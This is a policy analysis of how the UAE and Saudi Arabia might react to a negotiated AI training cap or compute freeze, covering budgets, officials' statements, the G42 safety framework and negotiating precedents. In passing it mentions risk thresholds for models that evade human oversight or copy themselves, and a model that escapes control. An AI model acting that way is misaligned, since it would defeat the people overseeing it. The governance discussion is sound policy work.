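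An early compute freeze might bring Saudi Arabia some financial relief. PIF would no longer have to find tens of billions of dollars for data centers without firm tenants, and it could blame an international agreement for dropping a target it might have missed anyway. A training cap after 2030 would be much worse, because by then the kingdom might have borrowed to build several gigawatts of data centers.

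More war would leave both countries less able to absorb a loss. Jihad Azour, the IMF's director for the Middle East, warned in October that the reserves protecting the region's economies were finite (Fitzgerald, 2026, *IMF official says Iran war price shock buffers are narrowing*). On the day Saudi Arabia approved its 2027 budget, the Saudi-led coalition, which was again fighting Yemen's Houthi movement, reported an attack on a tower in Riyadh's financial center.

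### Would a halt end the plan for life after oil?

Losing AI would arguably damage the Gulf states' plans beyond oil. Few other industries could bring the UAE tens of billions of dollars a year, use its cheap energy and make larger powers depend on it. Tourism brings in a lot of money but gives Abu Dhabi little influence in Washington. Gulf leaders have also spent years presenting AI as the industry that will follow oil, and a compute freeze would halt that plan just as the first large data centers open.

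The budget figures suggest that the loss would do limited harm to state finances. Before the war, the IMF expected the UAE's yearly non-oil revenue to be about $58 billion higher in 2030 than in 2025, and it named tourism, construction and finance as important sources of economic growth. It expected AI to help, but its forecast did not depend on a 5 GW campus. In Saudi Arabia, the money raised for Humain is less than 1% of GDP, and the kingdom is also spending heavily on tourism projects such as the Red Sea resorts and Qiddiya, an entertainment city near Riyadh.

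The calmer view is more convincing for a halt in the next few years. Both countries would lose the chance of a large new industry, but neither would lose much of its present income. The case for alarm grows as they build more computing capacity, particularly in the UAE, where the planned campus is very large relative to the economy. Even there, the IMF forecast before the war that oil and gas revenue in 2030 would be almost as high as in 2025, so a halt of several years would leave time to develop other industries.

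## What Gulf governments have said and signed about limits on AI

The UAE has publicly rejected a halt. Its AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said in October 2026 that the country would not slow AI down or ask companies to stop. He also wants AI companies to be held accountable and the major powers to agree on rules for AI in weapons. Saudi officials have talked about using AI responsibly, but their best-known recent statements do not mention a halt.

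Both countries have signed declarations on AI safety, but none of these limits training. Two Abu Dhabi organizations, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, went further than either government in 2024, when they pledged not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks within limits they had set.

### The UAE's answer to the slowdown calls

In a CNBC interview that Al Bayan summarized in Arabic on October 8, Al Olama described the UAE's position as cautious optimism. He accepted that AI carries some risks but ruled out scenarios of outright destruction, and he thought the global debate had become dangerously pessimistic. Discussing the recent leaks and break-ins at AI labs, he said people greatly exaggerate what AI systems can do.

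His main complaint was that the companies call themselves "labs", which he argued gives the false impression that they are nonprofits working for the public good, when they are businesses seeking revenue. He would rather discuss how to hold them responsible than whether the technology is dangerous. He also said that the UAE already has rules that keep AI under control without restricting innovation, and that no other country has similar ones. In Al Bayan's account, he named none of these rules and said nothing to suggest that any of them limits the size of a training run.

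Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE's president, was blunter two days earlier at the opening of an AI fair in Abu Dhabi. He dismissed talk of a slowdown as empty chatter and said everyone is moving ahead at full power, according to Peljto (2026), *Al Banai na sajmu AI u Abu Dabiju*, a Serbian news report. Al Bannai is also secretary general of the Advanced Technology Research Council (allai.events, *Ai Everything Abu Dhabi 2026*). The council oversees the Technology Innovation Institute, so he is responsible for one of the two organizations that made the 2024 pledge.

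The UAE held this view before the 2026 debate began. At an earlier Dubai AI Week, Al Olama described the country's approach as acceleration and did not want it drawn into arguments over regulation versus innovation (Economy Middle East, *Dubai AI Week*). Days after the slowdown calls of September 2026, he called data centers "more important than bridges" (Stan, 2026, *UAE minister*). He was talking about the war, in which the American software company Salesforce lost both of its UAE data centers on the first day, and he said the UAE would stop advertising where such sites are. Although he was not discussing treaties, the remark suggests that the UAE would be hard to persuade to stop building data centers.

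Al Olama argued that AI is too useful to hold back and that its dangers are overstated. President Trump instead described AI as a race, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). A treaty that also bound China would address much of Trump's objection but very little of Al Olama's.

Both Emirati officials were responding to company leaders who wanted the industry to slow down, not to an agreement that Washington and Beijing had already accepted. The UAE has not published a position on such an agreement.

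### Access to AI and rules for weapons

Al Olama had given a different kind of speech in July at the United Nations' first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. He warned that AI could become tyrannical unless "the many ... not just the few" had access to it, as The National (2026) reported. To prevent that, he wanted technological infrastructure spread around the world. He also called for an independent judiciary so that institutions like the UN could shape the future of AI.

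The call for infrastructure suits the UAE, since G42 hopes to sell computing to billions of people abroad. It conflicts directly with a compute freeze, which would keep the present distribution of chips in place, with most of them in the United States and China. It would conflict less with a training cap, which would still allow construction.

The idea of a judiciary is more surprising, because a court with power over AI companies would be a stronger international institution than any the UAE has signed up to so far. Al Olama did not say what powers it would have in the remarks The National reported, so it is unclear whether he meant a real court or a general principle of independent oversight. Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain and Oman were also due to take part in the Geneva session. The dialogue resumes in New York in May 2027.

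Al Olama does want limits on AI in weapons. In mid-October, within a week of the CNBC interview, he said the major powers must agree on how to regulate AI in destructive systems (Christou, 2026, *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms*). In March 2025 Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told delegates in Geneva that the line between civilian and military technology was becoming a "grey area". He wanted governments to treat AI safety and defense as a joint concern and warned that a divided world would struggle to set standards (The National, 2025).

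The UAE has been more cautious in its votes than in these speeches. In November 2023 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on the first resolution about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The resolution mainly asked the UN secretary-general to collect countries' views and write a report, and it banned nothing. It passed 164 to 5, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia were among the eight countries that abstained.

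Since then the war has given the UAE a direct reason to worry about cheap armed drones. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, a first step toward negotiating a possible treaty, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Governments have also been discussing military AI more broadly since 2023, at the UN and at a separate series of summits, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict. Al Olama's call for agreement among the major powers fits these talks, but it relies on the United States and China to act first, so the UAE can support a deal without giving up anything until they reach one.

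A government can consistently oppose a halt and favor these limits. A rule that a human must approve every strike restricts how armies use a model but not how companies train one, so it would leave the data centers in Abu Dhabi just as busy. Holding companies responsible for harm would cost OpenAI more than G42, which mostly provides the computing. The UAE publicly supports limits that would cost it little and opposes the one that would cost it most, so its support for AI weapons rules is weak evidence that it would support a training cap. Its position could still be sincere, since many people with no money in AI hold the same views.

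Some proposals, such as Amodei's outline for legislation, fall between the two. Its compulsory testing might count as the kind of accountability Al Olama wants, but its waiting period is closer to slowing AI development. Al Olama has not clearly endorsed or rejected either measure.

### What Saudi officials have said

Saudi statements from the months around the slowdown calls are mostly about adopting AI. On September 3, 2026, Abdullah Alkhodairi, a strategy chief at the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), which is in charge of AI policy, said the kingdom was moving to an "AI-first" approach. This meant that designers of services and products should consider AI from the start, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *DeepFest Highlights Saudi Arabia’s Next Phase of AI Adoption on Third Day* (2026). The day before Amodei's call, Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity,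 capital, market access* (2026) described what the kingdom was offering foreign AI firms.

When Saudi officials talk about limits on AI, they mean limits on its use. The labor minister, Ahmed Al-Rajhi, has stressed the need for responsible AI in shaping the future of work (Zawya, *Saudi minister underscores need for responsible AI to shape future of work*). SDAIA's 2023 ethics principles classify AI systems by risk and prohibit those with unacceptable risk, such as systems that exploit children. The principles don't limit the size of the models a company can train.

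Prince Turki Al-Faisal, a former intelligence chief, came closer to a general warning in August. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that he called AI a blessing that could turn into a curse without controls on its use, and that he pointed to the controls the kingdom already has. He spoke as chairman of a research center, so his remarks are not government policy.

None of these statements addresses a halt, and most came before the September calls. If a Saudi minister, SDAIA or Humain has since taken a public position on a halt, it has attracted little attention. Saudi Arabia may have less reason than the UAE to speak up, since any clear position would annoy somebody it depends on. It needs licenses from a president who opposes a slowdown, and it wants business from American labs whose leaders support one.

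### Opinion pieces in Gulf newspapers

Newspapers in both countries have printed views much more favorable to a slowdown. Wade argued in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, that businesses could use the time to catch up. A columnist in Al Bayan, which belongs to the Dubai government's media company, called Trump's refusal to control AI development the greater danger. Four days later, the same newspaper reported Al Olama's refusal to slow AI development.

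In Saudi Arabia, *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong* (Ramos, 2026) criticized the call from the other direction. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, saw the call as progress that could achieve nothing if the US government kept rejecting regulation. In the Arab News feature *Saudi Arabia's AI ambitions put human oversight in focus*, Hussain (2026) asked how much authority machines should have in transport and logistics.

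These articles give their writers' views and do not commit any government. But the Gulf press rarely challenges its rulers on matters they consider sensitive, so the articles' publication suggests that the subject is not taboo.

### What the two governments have signed

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have joined several international statements on AI since 2023.

| Text | Who agreed | Main commitment |
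|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | UAE, Saudi Arabia, 26 other countries and the EU | Identify the risks of frontier models together and support shared research on them |
| UN General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | All UN members, without a vote | Avoid or stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | UAE, Saudi Arabia, 25 other countries and the EU | Work out at what point a model's risks become severe |
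| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | UAE and about 60 other signatories | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable |

None of these texts is a binding treaty, and none provides for inspections or penalties. They set no limit on training compute, so a Gulf state could host a training run of any size without breaking them.

In the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit, held in Britain, the signatories recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. Al Olama's 2026 dismissal of destruction scenarios is hard to reconcile with that statement, although he could reply that the declaration describes a possibility rather than making a forecast. China and the United States also signed it, so it is one of the few AI safety texts that both Gulf states share with both powers.

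The Seoul statement came closest to a limit on models themselves. Ministers agreed to help define thresholds beyond which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples included a model that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and one that could evade human oversight or copy itself without permission. Whether a model crosses such a threshold depends on what it can do, not on its size. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit nine months later, but the Paris statement contained no such thresholds.

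By then the emphasis had moved from safety to access. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration in Paris, while the UAE signed. The declaration from the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was again voluntary and dealt mostly with spreading AI's benefits. This suits the UAE, whose minister prefers to talk about access and infrastructure.

Qatar and Kuwait did not sign the texts issued at Bletchley or Seoul. Few governments were invited to either summit, so the missing signatures do not mean that the two countries objected.

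### The pledges of G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies and research organizations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Only two, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, were from the Gulf. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and xAI also signed, so the pledge covers many of the foreign companies that rent, or may rent, computing in the region. Humain was not among the signatories because it had not been founded yet.

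Each signatory promised to do the following:

1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before and during training, and before releasing it.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless the company reduced them.
3. Explain how it would keep the risks below those thresholds.
4. Publish all this in a safety framework before the Paris summit.

Each signatory has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. This is the firmest known commitment to stop by any Gulf organization, but it is voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds. The pledge covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, which probably excludes everything Gulf developers have trained recently.

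G42 published its framework in February 2025. It initially covers two dangers, help with biological weapons and help with cyberattacks, and G42 may add others later. G42 first compares a new model with other companies' models. If the new model scores lower on the relevant tests than an outside model known to be safely below a threshold, G42 presumes the new model is below it too. Otherwise, G42 runs more detailed tests. G42's models have trailed the most capable models, so most would probably pass this first comparison.

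G42 requires two kinds of protection for a model that reaches a threshold, and it has a separate rule for what happens if each fails. Suppose a model in training turns out to be able to guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. G42 would have to secure the model's parameters against theft, because a thief could run the model without safeguards. If it could not secure them to the required level, it would have to pause further development of the model's capabilities. It would also have to stop users from getting the dangerous help. If it could secure the parameters but not prevent misuse, it would have to restrict the model's release but could keep training.

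The pause condition resembles the capability thresholds in Amodei's plan, so G42 has accepted for itself, in principle, a rule similar to one that Amodei wants governments to impose. But this rule is very different from a training halt. G42's pause would apply to one model and end as soon as its security was good enough, whereas a training cap would apply to every model above a certain size, however well its developer protected it.

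G42 also enforces the framework itself. A board of its executives, including its general counsel and the heads of responsible AI and technology risk, oversees it. The framework covers G42's models, so it would not stop OpenAI, which has its own framework, from training in Abu Dhabi.

The Technology Innovation Institute seems to have done less. It had pledged to publish a framework by February 2025, but when METR, an American group that tests AI models, compared 12 companies' published frameworks that December, it included G42's and none from the institute.

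A framework would matter particularly for the institute because anyone can download the parameters of its Falcon models. The institute would have to find any danger before release, since it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied, whereas G42 can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers. Falcon models are probably still too weak for this to be urgent.

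## How Gulf governments could act if a halt were negotiated

If the United States and China agreed on a training cap, the UAE would probably accept it and offer its data centers for computing that was still legal. Saudi Arabia would be more likely to delay and bargain first. Both would resist a compute freeze before they had built most of what they plan. Neither could easily become a haven for training that other countries had banned, because Washington could withhold much of what it would need.

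These are judgments from past conduct and present interests, as neither government has published a plan. Each could take one of five courses, combine them, or move from one to another:

- follow Washington;
- oppose the halt or delay it;
- stay outside and host training that others forbid;
- join in return for exemptions or payment;
- join and offer sites for inspected, permitted computing.

### Follow Washington

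Both countries rely on the United States for chips and for protection against Iran. They can follow Washington today without giving anything up, because President Trump also opposes a slowdown. If a later president backed a halt, following Washington would require a sacrifice, and the UAE has accepted such a bargain before.

In 2009 the UAE signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. The UAE gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, the two processes that can also make material for bombs. It also accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access. In return it got access to American nuclear technology, and four reactors now supply about a quarter of its electricity. According to War on the Rocks, American officials called these terms the "gold standard" but struggled to get other countries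 to accept them, and Russia and China won contracts by asking for less.

The agreement resembles a training cap. Enrichment makes the fuel that a reactor uses, much as training makes the model that inference uses. If the UAE gave up large training runs, it could still sell inference, just as it runs reactors without enriching uranium.

A training cap would differ in two ways from the UAE's 2009 pledge not to enrich uranium. The UAE had no enrichment plant and could buy fuel abroad, so it gave up only the option of building one, whereas a training cap would reduce the income from data centers it is already building. A cap would also be harder to verify, because the same chips can do both training and inference, while inspectors can easily tell an enrichment plant from a reactor.

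Following Washington's lead on a halt would work only if Washington took a clear position and kept it. In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear agreement. According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), Trump then insisted that the agreement depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which Arab states recognize Israel, although the agreement's text contains no such condition. The consultancy Rosa & Roubini (2026) concludes that Gulf governments have reason to discount American commitments. A Gulf state could turn away customers for AI training to please one president, and the next president could then drop the halt.

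### Oppose or delay

Every year without a halt gives the Gulf another year of construction and rent, so its governments could profit from delaying a halt even if one eventually comes. Saudi Arabia has used delay for decades to protect its oil income. *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (Depledge, De Pryck and Roberts, 2023) traces the tactic to the start of the UN climate talks in the early 1990s, when Saudi Arabia and allied oil exporters refused to accept any majority voting rule. Almost all substantive decisions in those talks still need consensus, so two or three countries can block one.

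Depledge and her co-authors cite a count of 45 acts of Saudi obstruction in open meetings between 2012 and 2018. In many of them, Saudi negotiators held up a subject they cared little about to gain ground on one that mattered to them. Depledge told E&E News, in *Oil kingdom and a 'high priest' stall action for 30 years*, that a country happy to see talks fail has "tremendous leverage" over the others.

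The tactic still worked in November 2026, when the COP31 climate conference in Turkey ended without a political agreement, the first such failure since 2009. *Saudi Arabia's influence loomed large over failed COP31 deal* (Volcovici and McFarlane, 2026) reports that negotiators from several regions said the main cause was resistance, led by Saudi Arabia, to language on reducing reliance on fossil fuels.

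Saudi Arabia can also win where countries vote. In October 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, met to adopt a charge on ships' carbon emissions that they had approved in draft that April. Offshore Energy (2025) reports that Singapore put forward a motion to postpone the decision for a year. Saudi Arabia called a vote on the motion on the last day and won by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Lloyd's List. The motion would have failed if four of the 57 had voted against it.

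The IMO had promised to resume the postponed session after 12 months, but it never did. Its members met again in December 2026 and agreed only on an outline for a weaker text. The new rules would start in 2029, two years later than first planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030, according to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026).

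Almost 14 months passed between the October vote and the end of the December meeting. A similar delay would matter more in AI, because the world's AI compute would nearly triple in that time at its recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year. A freeze agreed after such a delay would leave far more chips in use than one agreed at the start.

Saudi Arabia had powerful allies in the shipping talks, but it would not have them if it opposed a halt that both the United States and China wanted. The United States had threatened sanctions on countries that approved the emissions charge, according to PortCalls' *Shipping emissions pact fails to get approval, talks to resume next year*, and Russia and China also voted for the delay.

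The two powers would not need Saudi Arabia's vote either, because they could sign a treaty between themselves and refuse chips to anyone outside it. Saudi Arabia matters in climate talks partly because it produces so much of the world's oil, but the Gulf has little of the world's AI compute. The 200 MW nearly ready in Abu Dhabi equals about 6% of what OpenAI and Anthropic alone had at the end of 2025.

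### Stay outside and host forbidden training

A country that stayed outside a halt could sell computing capacity for AI training, which no member could do. Some tenants may already pay SpaceX up to $50 billion a year per gigawatt for capacity at short notice. At that price, the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would earn $10 billion a year, compared with about $2.6 billion at an ordinary rent. The extra $7.4 billion would add less than 5% to the UAE's state revenue, and the UAE would need chips, engineers and an AI lab to earn it.

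At 3 kilowatts per chip, a 200 MW site in the UAE could power about 67,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. On the assumptions used earlier, these could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about six months, so a haven for banned training could exceed even a high cap on training compute. But OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate the site, and they would have to obey American law. If the UAE seized the computers, it would get no more chips or spare parts from the United States. Chinese chips would not be a substitute if China had joined the halt.

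A haven with a fixed stock of chips would still become more dangerous over time. If training methods kept improving at the threefold yearly rate mentioned earlier, after three years the same six-month run would produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train today. Progress would probably be slower, because a halt would leave fewer researchers working on them.

No Gulf developer has publicly reported a training run close to 10²⁷ FLOP, so a training haven in the Gulf would need people with experience of much larger runs. It could afford them, since $7.4 billion would pay 1,000 researchers $5 million a year each and leave $2.4 billion. Recruiting them would be harder, because many of the best candidates are American or live in the United States. In October 2022 the US government barred Americans from supporting advanced chip factories in China without a license, and American equipment makers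 withdrew staff within days. It could also bar Americans from supporting a training haven without a license.

The leading American labs would have little reason to move to the Gulf to keep training during a halt. Most of their customers are in countries that would probably join the halt, and those countries could ban models trained in breach of it. The labs also have huge contracts for data centers, which they could not move. The US government could also stop them from exporting their models. The AI Diffusion Rule, now repealed, would have required a license to send the parameters of the most capable unpublished models abroad.

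A new company is a more plausible tenant. Researchers who rejected the halt could start from an open model, as Humain did with MiniMax-M3, and train it further with Gulf money. They would begin behind the leading labs, but those labs would not advance during a halt.

A Gulf state that hosted training during a halt would also need protection from attack. A government that believed a training run could end in catastrophe might treat the site as a military threat, and Iran has already shown that missiles can reach Gulf data centers. The UAE relies on American forces for much of its defense, so it could hardly host training that the US government considered that dangerous.

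A Gulf state could realistically become a haven for AI training only if Washington tolerated it. That could happen if Congress capped training on American soil but not at foreign sites, or if the United States stayed out of a halt that most other countries had joined. In either case Abu Dhabi would gain business without defying its main protector, although in the first case Congress could extend the cap to foreign sites with a short amendment.

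### Join in return for exemptions or payment

Saudi Arabia has long argued that countries harmed by a global agreement deserve help. Article 4.8 of the 1992 UN climate convention requires governments to consider how their climate policies affect other countries' economies, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27–30 April 2015* (2015) explains. Saudi Arabia first demanded compensation for lost oil revenue and later asked for help to diversify its economy. Before the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009, the Saudi negotiator Mohammad al-Sabban said oil exporters wanted foreign investment, technology, insurance and funding, according to Deccan Herald's *Saudis seek compensation for non-consumption of oil*.

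These demands have won Saudi Arabia a lot of attention but little money. Research cited by Depledge and colleagues found that the harm climate policy does to other economies became the fourth most discussed substantive issue at the UN talks. Donor countries did not want to pay oil exporters for lost sales. Saudi Arabia tied its claims to those of countries threatened by rising seas and extreme weather, which slowed help for those countries too.

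The kingdom could make a similar argument about AI. It spent years asking for help to build industries other than oil, and a halt would restrict one of the main industries it chose. Still, few governments would want to compensate countries with some of the world's largest state funds. Under an early cap, Abu Dhabi would also lose only a little over $900 million a year in rent at its first site, which it could easily bear.

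Exemptions are easier to grant than cash payments. Under a low cap, the UAE could ask to keep training its university's models. Under a compute freeze, it could ask to finish buildings it had already started. If the freeze raised rents by 30%, the right to fill the next 800 MW at Stargate UAE with chips would be worth about $6.7 billion a year in extra profit, based on the earlier estimates of rent and costs.

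The UAE could also demand that no neighbor get better terms. The United States gave it such a guarantee in the 2009 nuclear agreement, according to Rosa & Roubini. If the United States offers enrichment technology elsewhere in the region, the UAE has the right to revisit its own deal, according to FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank (2026). The new Saudi agreement will soon test that guarantee. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) notes that Saudi Arabia does not have to adopt the Additional Protocol and may eventually enrich uranium to up to 20%. Enrichment would depend on a two-year joint study. AGSI expects the agreement to take effect in December 2026, though the new Democratic majorities in Congress could make it hard to carry out.

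The two nuclear agreements give Gulf governments reasons both to sign a halt agreement early and to hold out. The UAE signed its nuclear agreement early and has four working reactors. Saudi Arabia held out for 17 more years and got looser terms, but it has not yet chosen a reactor. Holding out would do more damage in AI, because chips lose much of their value within about five years, and a country that spent that time bargaining could miss a generation of them.

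Too many exemptions would defeat the halt. The new shipping text includes an option based on an idea from a group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq. It would let a company that missed its emissions target invest in cleaner shipping, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into a common fund, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). A Gulf negotiator might similarly propose letting an AI developer exceed the cap if it paid for safety research. But no amount of safety research would make up for a model that escaped control, in the way that cuts elsewhere can make up for a ship's emissions. The United States and China would therefore have good reason to refuse, and any exemption they granted would lead other countries to ask for the same.

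### Join and host inspected computing

Under a training cap, most of the computing the Gulf wants to sell would still be legal, but owners would have to show that they were not training forbidden models. A country that made inspection easy could attract tenants and might get chips sooner than its rivals. The UAE has made a start. G42 has agreed to build a monitoring system to American specifications, and the country already admits nuclear inspectors under the Additional Protocol.

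A Gulf site could also host work that no single country should control. Kazakhstan, for example, hosts a reserve of reactor fuel that the IAEA owns and can sell to countries cut off from other suppliers. The UAE and Kuwait each gave $10 million toward it. A treaty could similarly allow a few large training runs for medicine or safety research at a jointly inspected data center, and the Gulf has the money and electricity for one.

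The UAE would have to satisfy both China and the United States to be that host. The strict draft treaty described earlier would require inspectors from both countries to approve many training runs in writing. But the Pentagon might object to Chinese inspectors working so close to Al Dhafra Air Base, and Beijing might see the campus as an American site, particularly if G42 becomes an American company.

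The war makes inspection harder too. Inspectors need a full list of sites, but the UAE wants to keep the locations secret and may put some sites inside mountains. It could give inspectors the list in confidence, but one leak would help Iran choose targets. Tenants would also worry about leaks, because an inspector with too much access could steal a model's parameters.

Even if the UAE solved these problems, it would compete with places such as Texas and Norway, which could also accept inspectors and are out of range of Iran's missiles. The Gulf would have to win tenants with cheap power and fast construction, as it does now. Inspected hosting would therefore preserve much of the Gulf's present business, but it would not bring the high rents of a monopoly.

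### Why the UAE and Saudi Arabia might differ

The UAE has more reason to cooperate with Washington than to defy it. Washington could withdraw the chip license exemption for the UAE government and G42, the UAE's main project depends on American tenants, and MGX owns shares in American labs. The UAE has also cooperated before, accepting strict nuclear terms in 2009 and joining the Abraham Accords in 2020.

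The UAE would find a compute freeze much harder to accept than a training cap. It has just left OPEC, which limited its oil output, and a freeze would impose a new quota on its chips.

Saudi Arabia is more used to holding out and has more partners to turn to. In August 2026 it signed a mutual defense agreement with Turkey and nuclear-armed Pakistan, according to The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026). Steptoe's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* reports that during the dispute over the nuclear deal, a Saudi commentator close to the royal court warned that the kingdom could work with China if the United States pushed too hard. That threat would be much weaker if China had also signed the halt.

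Saudi Arabia could support or oppose a halt. A halt would ease some of the strain on its weaker budget, but it would also leave Humain far behind the UAE's G42, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman might find harder to accept than the cost of building. Saudi Arabia and the UAE would each watch closely what the other got, so a special quota for one would probably lead the other to demand its own.

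Qatar and Kuwait would have less say. Much of their AI investment is abroad, where the host countries' rules would apply whatever the two governments decided. Both would probably follow US policy.

### How the form of halt changes the choice

The table gives the most likely course for each country, on the assumption that the United States and China both support the halt.

| Form of halt | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
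|---|---|---|
| High training cap (10²⁶ FLOP) | Follow Washington and offer inspected sites | Join after bargaining over chip supplies |
| Low training cap (10²⁴ FLOP) | Join, but seek an exemption for its university's models | Join, but seek an exemption for Arabic models |
| Compute freeze in the next few years | Resist, then ask for a quota | Delay, then ask for a quota |
| Compute freeze after most sites are built | Support | Support |
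| Timed wait | Follow Washington | Follow Washington |

Gulf governments would find a cap on training easier to accept than other kinds of cap, because inference and construction would continue. Even a strict training cap would probably leave a data center site with most of its rent, and few governments would oppose both Washington and Beijing to protect the rest.

With a compute freeze, the start date matters most. By the earlier estimates, a freeze would eventually add about $3.9 billion a year to the rent of each gigawatt already running, but cost the owner about $4.5 billion a year in extra profit on each gigawatt it could no longer build. A country would therefore gain overall if slightly more than half of its planned capacity was running when the freeze began. That is about 2.7 GW of the 5 GW planned in Abu Dhabi, or 1.6 GW of the 3 GW that Humain wants by 2030.

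Abu Dhabi would need about 2.7 GW of capacity before a freeze paid off. A freeze at 200 MW would gain it about $0.8 billion a year and cost it about $22 billion. It is unlikely to reach 2.7 GW before 2029, since Epoch AI does not expect the first full gigawatt until about January 2028. The calculation assumes that Abu Dhabi owns the chips and collects the higher rent. If tenants with long leases kept most of the increase, the capacity needed would be higher.

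Slow negotiations over a freeze could speed up construction. If governments expected quotas to depend on the chips each country had when the treaty took effect, every Gulf fund would have a reason to buy as many as possible before then. Negotiators could prevent that rush by basing quotas on an earlier date, but the UAE would then get a very small quota and have more reason to resist.

### The Manchester Compact and the G20

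No government is formally negotiating a global training halt, but Britain has opened talks on a milder agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced in September 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a global AI deal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On November 30 he proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

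Saudi Arabia is a G20 member and could probably sign this without giving up much. None of the three measures limits the size of a training run or stops a data center, and Saudi officials already speak in favor of responsible AI. The independent checks would apply mainly to the labs that build frontier models, none of which is Saudi.

If the talks moved on to compute limits, Saudi Arabia would be well placed to delay them. The G20 works by consensus, as the climate talks do, so one determined member can weaken or block a text. The United States could well side with Saudi Arabia again. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's analysis, lists American reservations and China's own ambitions among the gaps Britain has to bridge.

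Britain could avoid a Saudi veto by working with a smaller group of willing countries, the approach the Greek headline suggests. The UAE is not a G20 member, though recent hosts have often invited it as a guest. It could join the smaller group, which would give it a say in inspection rules before they became binding. That would be useful to a country that wants to host inspected computing.

No Gulf government appears to have responded publicly to the Compact in its first days. The closest thing to a signal is a July call in which Burnham and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, discussed working together more closely on AI (Shehadi, 2026, *Andy Burnham discusses war and investment with Gulf leaders*). The call came before the Compact, so it is not evidence that the UAE supports it.

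Gulf governments could also act through the UN, where every Gulf state is a member. AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres called in November for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting an international agreement ahead of its own AI law. If Saudi Arabia delayed an agreement at the G20, it could therefore hold up British legislation too.
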